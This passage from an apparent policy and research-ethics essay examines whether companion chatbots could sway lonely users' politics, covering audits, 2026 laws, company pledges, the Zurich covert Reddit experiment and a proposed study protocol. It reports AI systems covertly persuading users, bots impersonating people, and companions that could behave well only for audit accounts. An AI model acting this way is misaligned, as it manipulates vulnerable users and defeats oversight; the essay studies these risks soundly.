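Notices can also be poorly timed. One that appears after three hours of continuous use will never reach someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night, however attached she becomes.

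Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding isolated users that a chatbot isn't human could harm them. Someone who feels that only a chatbot cares about her may feel more alone after each reminder. Researchers have not established how often this happens. It would be prudent to test reminders on lonely users before requiring them every few hours, and to avoid showing one just after a user discloses something painful. A clear notice at the start, and an honest answer whenever a user asks if the chatbot is human, would prevent deception without repeated reminders.

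### Outside audits

Users can't see a companion's standing instructions or other users' conversations. An outside auditor can look for a slant by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the replies. This could reveal, for example, that a companion started favouring one party in the week after a software update.

The number of replies needed depends on the size of the change:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

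Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of replies that favour one side before and after the change, and *n* is the number of replies the auditor needs in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The number 7.84 comes from that 80% and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The auditor needs about 90 replies per round to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, and about 1,560 to detect a rise from 50% to 55%.

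Covert persuasion would be harder to find. The secretly instructed assistant in the basic-income experiment raised the topic in 3.4% of conversations. An auditor would need about 87 similar conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one mention, and a single mention would not look suspicious.

An auditor's new test account has no history, so it can't show how a companion treats someone it has talked to for two years. Auditors would need to maintain accounts for months or get permission to load invented memories. On platforms with user-made characters, they can test only a sample of the characters. A dishonest operator might also recognise the test accounts and make its companions behave well for them.

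Audits for extremism need specialist knowledge. Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) that generic tests miss differences in how jihadists, right-wing extremists and violent misogynists use language and symbols. They want developers to run tests that reflect these differences and to publish the results. The Elevate benchmark is one attempt to do this for conversations about grievances.

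Still, audits restrict nobody's conversations and can catch operators who break the other rules, so they are among the easiest safeguards to justify.

### Loneliness as data

Conversations with a companion chatbot often show that the user is lonely. She may write at three in the morning, never mention a friend and spend Christmas Day in the app. An operator could use that information to suggest a local walking group or to decide who should receive a political message. A sensible rule would allow the suggestion but forbid political targeting and any sale of the information.

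In the large British experiments, tailoring arguments to people's characteristics made the arguments only slightly more persuasive. A campaign might gain more by using loneliness to choose its audience, for example by reaching people who have nobody to tell them a claim is false. A ban on targeting would prevent this even if the messages were not tailored.

The Chinese measures generally forbid providers to give conversation data to third parties without clear consent, and they let users delete their chat histories. They also require providers to detect when a user is becoming too dependent and to show a prominent reminder. To do that, a company has to monitor users for signs of vulnerability, which produces the kind of information the other rules are meant to protect.

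Enforcement is difficult because a model can respond to signs of loneliness in a conversation without being told to and without a database field that labels the user as lonely. An inspector would find no record of the decision. Auditors could test for this behavior by comparing how a companion discusses politics with simulated users who have many friends and with others who have none.

### Referral to other people

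A companion can encourage its user to ring her sister, join a choir or talk to a neighbour. If this works, she spends more time with people who may disagree with her, which no adjustment to a chatbot can fully replace. The evidence that it works is indirect. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw others more, but nobody has shown that a companion's suggestions have the same effect. A company that earns money from time spent in its app also has little reason to make such suggestions persuasive.

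Referral works worst for the most isolated people, who may have nobody to ring. Repeated suggestions to contact someone could feel like rejection, and the people a user does know may be drawing him into an extremist group. The Chinese measures require providers to collect details such as an emergency contact and to notify that person when a user's life is in danger. If providers refused anyone who couldn't name a contact, they would exclude some of the people who most need company.

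### The law in December 2026

Most laws written for companion chatbots deal with self-harm, minors and disclosure. The table compares them with broader European rules.

| Law | What it mainly regulates | Does it cover political influence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation and exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | Possibly, if the harm is significant |
| EU political advertising regulation | Labelling and targeting of political messages | Yes, for advertising |
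| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, self-harm and minors | No |
| New York's Article 47 | Disclosure and self-harm | No |
| New York's Article 48, from January 2027 | Human-like behaviour towards minors and users of unverified age | Indirectly |
| China's interim measures | Dependence, manipulation, crises, minors and prohibited content | Yes, mainly to protect the state |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, where this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

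Loneliness by itself does not fall under the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices exclude it because anyone can experience it, so it is not a "specific social or economic situation", but they add that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques may still cover its exploitation. The vulnerability ban could also protect a lonely pensioner or disabled person because of their age or disability.

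The requirement of significant harm is a further obstacle. The Act's preamble gives physical health, psychological health and financial interests as the main examples, and voting for a different party damages none of these. A secretly sponsored companion that pushed someone towards violence would more plausibly meet this requirement than one that changed someone's mind about a driving charge.

The Act separately lists AI intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has moved to delay these duties from their original date of August 2026. They would not automatically apply to a companion made for friendship, but they might if its operator secretly used it to campaign.

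The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires labels that identify the sponsor, and it allows online targeting with personal data only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It prohibits profiling based on sensitive categories, such as health or political opinions. If a party paid a companion's maker to promote its candidate, the messages would probably count as advertising and need a label. An unintended slant from the model's training would not count as advertising, because nobody designed it to influence a vote.

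The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, contains no rule on political content. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. They must also maintain a protocol for suicidal users, tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. The law does not require regular reminders for adults. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

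In September 2026, California added a law focused on children. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Chatbot developers must also undergo independent audits of how they handle risks to children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Regulators could extend such audits to political slant, but the law doesn't require this.

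New York's Article 47 protects adults as well as children. *N.Y. General Business Law § 1701* requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. *N.Y. General Business Law § 1702* (2026) requires a notice at the start of an interaction (at most once a day), and every three hours if it continues, that the user is not communicating with a human. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

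Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) prohibits replies framed as the companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals. It also prohibits flattery, claims of human emotion, and encouragement to keep conversations secret or to self-isolate. A companion may not use personal details from an earlier session. Together, these rules would remove most of the ways a companion could use affection to influence a user's politics, although it could still present one-sided facts without calling them its opinion.

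The prohibitions apply unless the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. From January, an adult in New York who declines an age check should therefore get a companion with no opinions and no memory of earlier conversations. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would ban ordinary, useful behaviour in products such as tutoring tools. The law doesn't regulate political influence on adults who verify their age.

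Consumer law might fill part of the gap. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer-protection laws, alleging among other things that it deceived adults. A state could try the same approach against a company whose companion chatbot has a hidden political sponsor. But a law requiring chatbots to be politically balanced would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds.

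China's measures are the broadest. They forbid providers from catering to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. These rules protect adults of all ages. However, according to Just Security, the required safety assessment doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category.

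The same measures also require a political slant. They bar companions from producing content that goes against "core socialist values" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and they require training data to conform to those values. Lonely users in China therefore have some protection from manipulative companies, but none from companions that present only the political views the state allows. Any government that regulates political content in companions could be tempted to do the same, which is a reason to regulate pressure and hidden sponsorship instead.

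### What companies have promised

The main assistant companies have published policies on political neutrality. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda and makes an objective point of view the default. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit using its products for political campaigning. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinions on divisive issues. In 2024 Google had Gemini decline many questions about elections, which avoids bias but denies isolated users an ordinary discussion.

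The specialist companion companies, including the makers of Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, do not seem to have published comparable commitments. A companion app that runs on a large company's model isn't necessarily as neutral as that model, because these policies let business customers change some defaults. A platform of invented characters could hardly promise neutrality in every conversation, since a user may want to argue with a fictional senator. It could still promise not to secretly change a character's politics or accept payment to do so.

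Such promises would be easier to check if companies published their chatbots' standing instructions. After Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations in 2025, its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. Publication lets outsiders see the changes a company discloses, but it doesn't reveal a slant introduced in training, and readers have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

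## How to study the question ethically

The most direct way to learn whether companion chatbots can sway isolated people is to recruit lonely users, wait until they have grown fond of a chatbot, and then have it argue for a policy. If the chatbot can sway them, the experiment would do to its participants what people fear companies will do to users. But if nobody runs anything like it, legislators will have to guess when they write rules, and companies could still run the same test privately.

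*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind to medical trials in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. As in those trials, researchers should use the lowest dose that can answer the question, show that no safer method would work, and never choose people because they are unable to refuse. They should also justify including any vulnerable group, and here they can, because a study without lonely people could not answer the question.

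### Consent, deception and debriefing

People who know that a chatbot will try to persuade them are harder to persuade. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning cut attitude change by about half. Researchers could warn all participants and still compare lonely people with others, because the warning would weaken the effect in both groups. The comparison would be misleading only if lonely people took the warning more or less seriously than others did. But if the warning also halved the gap between the groups, researchers would need four times as many participants to detect it.

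One compromise is to describe the procedure honestly and hold back some details until the end. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people agreed to take part in a study of conversations with a chatbot that had a hidden incentive. The researchers used only everyday requests that involved no extreme or illegal harms. At the end of the session, they revealed the incentive and explained that they were studying covert influence.

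American ethics boards can also waive consent altogether. According to Sen and colleagues, a waiver requires that the risk be minimal, that participants' rights and welfare not be harmed by the waiver, and that the research be impracticable without it. Participants should also be told more afterwards where appropriate. It would be hard to meet the first two conditions in a study that uses a lonely person's affection for a chatbot to change her politics.

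Some researchers skip debriefing, which means explaining the study to participants afterwards. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts, some posing as human, gave awards to Reddit users. The researchers did not ask for consent and considered debriefing unviable, partly because users were unlikely to remember the interaction. That reason is plausible for an award from a stranger but not for companion chatbots, because people remember what a companion tells them.

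Debriefing participants can itself change their views. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Few people would object to this when the theory is about chemtrails, but a similar debriefing about rent control would replace one political influence with another. After a political study, researchers should explain the chatbot's instructions, correct any errors and supply the arguments it left out, without arguing for a side themselves.

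### Lasting effects

A debriefing may also miss some changes in belief. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that nobody had discussed. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points out of 100, although the conversations were not meant to change that belief. Researchers find such effects only if they look for them, so follow-up surveys protect participants as well as provide data.

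Ending a study can hurt people who have become attached to the chatbot. The British trial let participants say goodbye, but among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Attachment also weakens the right to withdraw, because a participant who dislikes the study may stay to avoid losing the chatbot. Researchers should therefore let people keep access after they quit. They should also not alter or remove a companion that someone already had.

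Chat logs raise a different problem because they describe people who never agreed to take part, such as the user's sister or former husband. Even research on public posts can cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts that its authors retracted after complaints, saying it had upset the community. Private conversations with a companion need more care. For *A Life of Its Own* (2026), researchers asked people about their intimate relationships with AI companions but did not access or store the companions' records. A study that needs only a count of political messages could use software that counts them on the user's own computer and sends back the totals.

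Persuasion research can also affect a real vote. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation would have moved about 21 of every 100 people on a hypothetical ballot. If all 632 people assigned to it voted and the effect lasted, that would be roughly 130 votes. That many votes would hardly matter in California but could decide a small town's vote on a driving charge.

Arguing in both directions reduces this risk if about as many participants hear one side as the other. In that experiment, the covert assistant argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, because more participants supported the policy than opposed it.

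### The experiment on r/changemyview

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They did not tell the users or the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, an AI judge chose among them, and one of 34 accounts posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, a model first read the user's earlier posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. By March 2025, the accounts had posted more than 1,500 comments.

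Some of the accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience. The researchers who ran the experiment also used software to guess users' traits, and their instructions to it falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

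Ho (2025) reports that an ethics committee reviewed the plan for the experiment as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarization. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

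The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

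Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people without their consent could be low-risk. Others pointed to harm beyond the people who received the replies. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members suspected one another of being bots. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias reproduced in the AI Incident Database, calls the experiment unethical and says the researchers also wronged the marginalized groups that the AI impersonated.

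The researchers could have used safer methods. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's users. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gave the criteria she would have used to judge the Zurich researchers' plan. She said research without consent should carry only everyday risks, seek worthwhile knowledge and be done only when no other method would work. Participants should be told as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She also said that research in a community needs the consent of whoever has authority there. The Zurich researchers did not get that consent.

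Other researchers also learned less from the experiment than they could have. The public archive does not record which model or method produced each comment, so nobody can use it to compare models or methods.

A similar experiment on companion users would be harder to defend. People go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, but someone who tells a companion about a bad day has not invited a political argument.

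### Two studies that asked first

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* seems to weaken the Zurich researchers' claim that they had to work in secret. Its participants consented knowing that they might encounter persuasive information but not which topic it would concern, which left the persuasion covert enough to study. The study also kept the stakes low by using a subject on which few people have firm views. The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia classed it as exempt.

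The platform immediately alerted the researchers to unsafe conversations so that they could respond. In the earlier test about social media, the assistant was instructed to stop advocating if a user showed distress, and never to discourage anyone from seeking help. Care after the experiment was weaker. The paper mentions no debriefing, and because the follow-up survey was cancelled, the researchers could not check whether the opinions they had changed returned to what they were before.

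Kirk and colleagues did more to protect participants' welfare, which was appropriate because their trial deliberately encouraged attachment. Participants gave informed consent and chose what to discuss from 25 topics. The political topics came from opinion polls on issues without a strong party divide. A "Report Harm" button let participants end any conversation and alert the researchers, and they used it only to report technical faults. The researchers also provided weekly debriefs and a long explanation at the end.

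In that trial, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, but enjoyment does not rule out harm. The researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one. For every 11 people in the first group, about one more than in the second grew sadder at parting while their enjoyment fell. An ethics board would have to weigh that harm against what researchers learned from the trial.

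### What each design can show

Most of the safer designs test only part of the argument.

| Design | What it can show | Main risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator analysis of existing trials | Whether lonely participants' views moved further | No new exposure, but often too few people |
| Low-stakes topics argued in both directions | Whether the same message moves lonely people further | Changes some real opinions; may not apply to heated issues |
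| Donated chat logs | How often politics comes up and who raises it | Exposes private lives; cannot show persuasion |
| Natural experiment when an app changes | What happens when people lose or keep a long-standing companion | Users may be distressed; other events may explain the result |
| Temporary abstention | What changes when people stop using the chatbot | May leave isolated users with nobody to talk to |
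| Simulated users | How a chatbot treats different kinds of user | Cannot show how people react |
| Audit without human subjects | Whether a chatbot has a slant or raises politics | Cannot show whether anyone changes their mind |

Moderator analysis of existing data should come first, because it exposes nobody to anything new. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best candidate. It measured loneliness and social contact, as well as opinions before and after each political conversation. About 1,000 people had up to 20 of these conversations each, which gives more precise results than a single conversation would. Since the chatbot always argued in favour, some of the change in opinion could come from people reconsidering the issue. Comparing warm with cold versions of the chatbot would largely avoid that problem.

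Donated chat logs would provide the missing evidence about exposure, but donors may differ from other users. In the first Character.AI survey, only about a fifth of participants donated their chats. People who discuss extreme politics with a companion may be among the least willing to share theirs.

Researchers can use natural experiments to study bonds that would take them years to create. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines users' psychological and social responses to disruptions on several platforms, and *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines China's new rules. A political study would have to survey users' opinions before the change, so researchers would need to keep a panel of companion users ready. It would also need a comparison group whose app did not change. People who stop using chatbots by choice are a poor substitute for people whose app changed, because whatever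 led them to stop could also have changed their politics. This problem applies to the 108 of 439 returning participants in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up who had stopped using chatbots.

Giving up AI for a study suits people who use it for work better than those who rely on it for company. Zhao and colleagues studied mostly practical users, yet about 9% of the answers about social life without AI described worse or mixed interactions. Researchers who ask isolated people to give up a companion chatbot should offer them human company in its place.

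Researchers can use simulated users to study messages that would be too dangerous to try on people. Anthis and colleagues asked people to rate simulated conversations, but such ratings show only how onlookers respond. A simulated lonely user may agree with everything because the model playing it was trained to be agreeable.

### Measuring isolation and loneliness separately

Two short questionnaires, both used in the British trial, cover most of what is needed. The UCLA-8 measures loneliness with questions such as how often people feel they lack companionship. The Lubben-6 measures isolation by asking how many relatives and friends people see or hear from, can confide in and can call on for help.

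A study of persuasion should keep the two scores apart, instead of combining them as Kirk and colleagues did, and test both at once:

*y* = *a* + *bM* + *cL* + *eI* + *d*(*M* × *L*) + *f*(*M* × *I*)

As before, *y* is a person's view, *M* is whether they received the message and *L* is their loneliness. The new term *I* is their isolation. The number *d* is how much further the message moves the lonelier of two equally isolated people, and *f* is how much further it moves the more isolated of two equally lonely people. If nearly all the lonely participants were also isolated, researchers could not tell *d* from *f*, so they should recruit plenty of people who are lonely but not isolated, or isolated but not lonely.

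The questionnaires should tell this group to count only humans as friends, because a user asked how many friends she can confide in may include her companion chatbot. Participants may also misremember their social interactions. Zhao and colleagues sent short daily surveys about these interactions, which are easier to answer accurately than questions about a typical month. Recent exclusion needs its own question, because a person with many friends may have just been excluded from one group.

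### How many people a study needs

Finding out whether a message works takes far fewer people than finding out whether it works better on one group than another. The standard errors published by Velez and colleagues show how large the difference is. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. For the covert campaign, it was 0.018 standard deviations with 2,566 participants.

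Suppose that half of those participants were lonely:

1. Each half has half as many people, so its standard error is larger by a factor of √2: 0.018 × 1.41 ≈ 0.025.
2. The gap between the halves contains the error of both, which adds another factor of √2. The standard error has now doubled: 0.018 × 2 = 0.036.
3. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance threshold, the gap must be 2.8 times its standard error: 0.036 × 2.8 ≈ 0.10.

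The smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect is therefore 0.10, about three times the covert campaign's overall effect of 0.034. Even a gap of 0.034 could mean that lonely people moved three times as much as others (0.051 versus 0.017).

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap of 0.034 would take 2,566 × (0.1008 ÷ 0.034)², or about 22,600 people. If only a fifth of the sample were lonely, the standard error would grow by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2, and the study would need about 35,000 people. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations to get their 2,566 final responses. At that rate, 22,600 responses would take nearly 44 million invitations.

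An open conversation is a better test because its effect is larger. The standard error of that effect was 0.027 with 1,406 people. If lonely people made up half the sample, the smallest detectable gap between them and the others would be 0.027 × 2 × 2.8, or about 0.15. The average effect was 0.36, so a study of this size could detect a difference if lonely people moved at least about one and a half times as far as others.

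Researchers need fewer participants if they use each person's full loneliness score instead of dividing people into two groups. If susceptibility rises steadily with loneliness and the scores follow a bell curve, this cuts the number needed by about a third. A study that is too small is also an ethical problem, because it exposes people to persuasion without enough participants to answer the question.

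### A protocol for an ethics board

The study below would test whether a familiar chatbot is more persuasive than an unfamiliar one, and whether lonely or isolated people are easier to persuade.

1. **Recruitment.** Researchers enrol 4,000 adults who already use chatbots, about half of them lonely. They first ask companion users to comment on the plan. They exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts or psychosis and direct them to help.
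2. **Consent.** Participants learn that the study is about chatbots' influence on opinions, that a chatbot may argue one side of a public issue, and that the details will come later. They also learn when their access to the chatbot will end.
3. **Familiarity.** For two weeks, everyone talks for ten minutes each weekday to a friendly chatbot that remembers them. It does not raise politics, claim feelings or discourage anyone from leaving.
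4. **Persuasion.** Each person then has one conversation, either with this chatbot or with an unfamiliar one. Half discuss an unrelated topic. With the others, the chatbot argues against their view on a minor issue, such as library fines, on which no vote is due. Researchers balance the numbers of supporters and opponents.
5. **Debriefing.** Immediately afterwards, participants see the chatbot's instructions and the best arguments it left out. They can withdraw their data.
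6. **Aftercare.** Participants, including those who quit, can use the friendly chatbot for four more weeks and keep a copy of their conversations. Surveys after four weeks and three months measure their opinions, loneliness and human contact.

The chatbot should use only facts that the researchers have checked. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling a model to be accurate cut false claims from 23% to 6% when it argued for conspiracy theories, so the instruction alone is not enough.

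If about 80% of participants finish, as in the basic-income experiment, the study will have 3,200 people. It could detect a gap of 0.10 standard deviations between lonely people and others, or an advantage of 0.10 for the familiar chatbot. A difference in that advantage between the two groups would have to be at least about 0.20 to be detected. Two weeks of friendly chat are a weak substitute for a two-year bond, and because participants are debriefed early, the study can't measure how long persuasion would last without a debriefing. A board should accept these limits because the alternatives would put participants at greater risk.

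The first 800 people should complete the four-week survey before anyone else begins. An independent monitor, whose decisions bind the researchers, would apply these stopping rules:

- If a participant writes about harming themselves or someone else, the conversation stops and a trained person contacts them.
- If a participant's loneliness rises by four points or more on the UCLA-8, which runs from 8 to 32, a researcher calls them and offers to end their participation with full pay.
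- If average loneliness among the first 800 rises by 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the fall in the abstention experiment, recruitment stops.
- If opinions remain shifted by more than 0.10 standard deviations four weeks after the debriefing, recruitment stops until the researchers have improved it.
- If an authority calls a vote on one of the issues, the researchers drop that issue the same day.
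- If the monitor finds that the chatbot encouraged anyone to harm themselves or others, the study ends.
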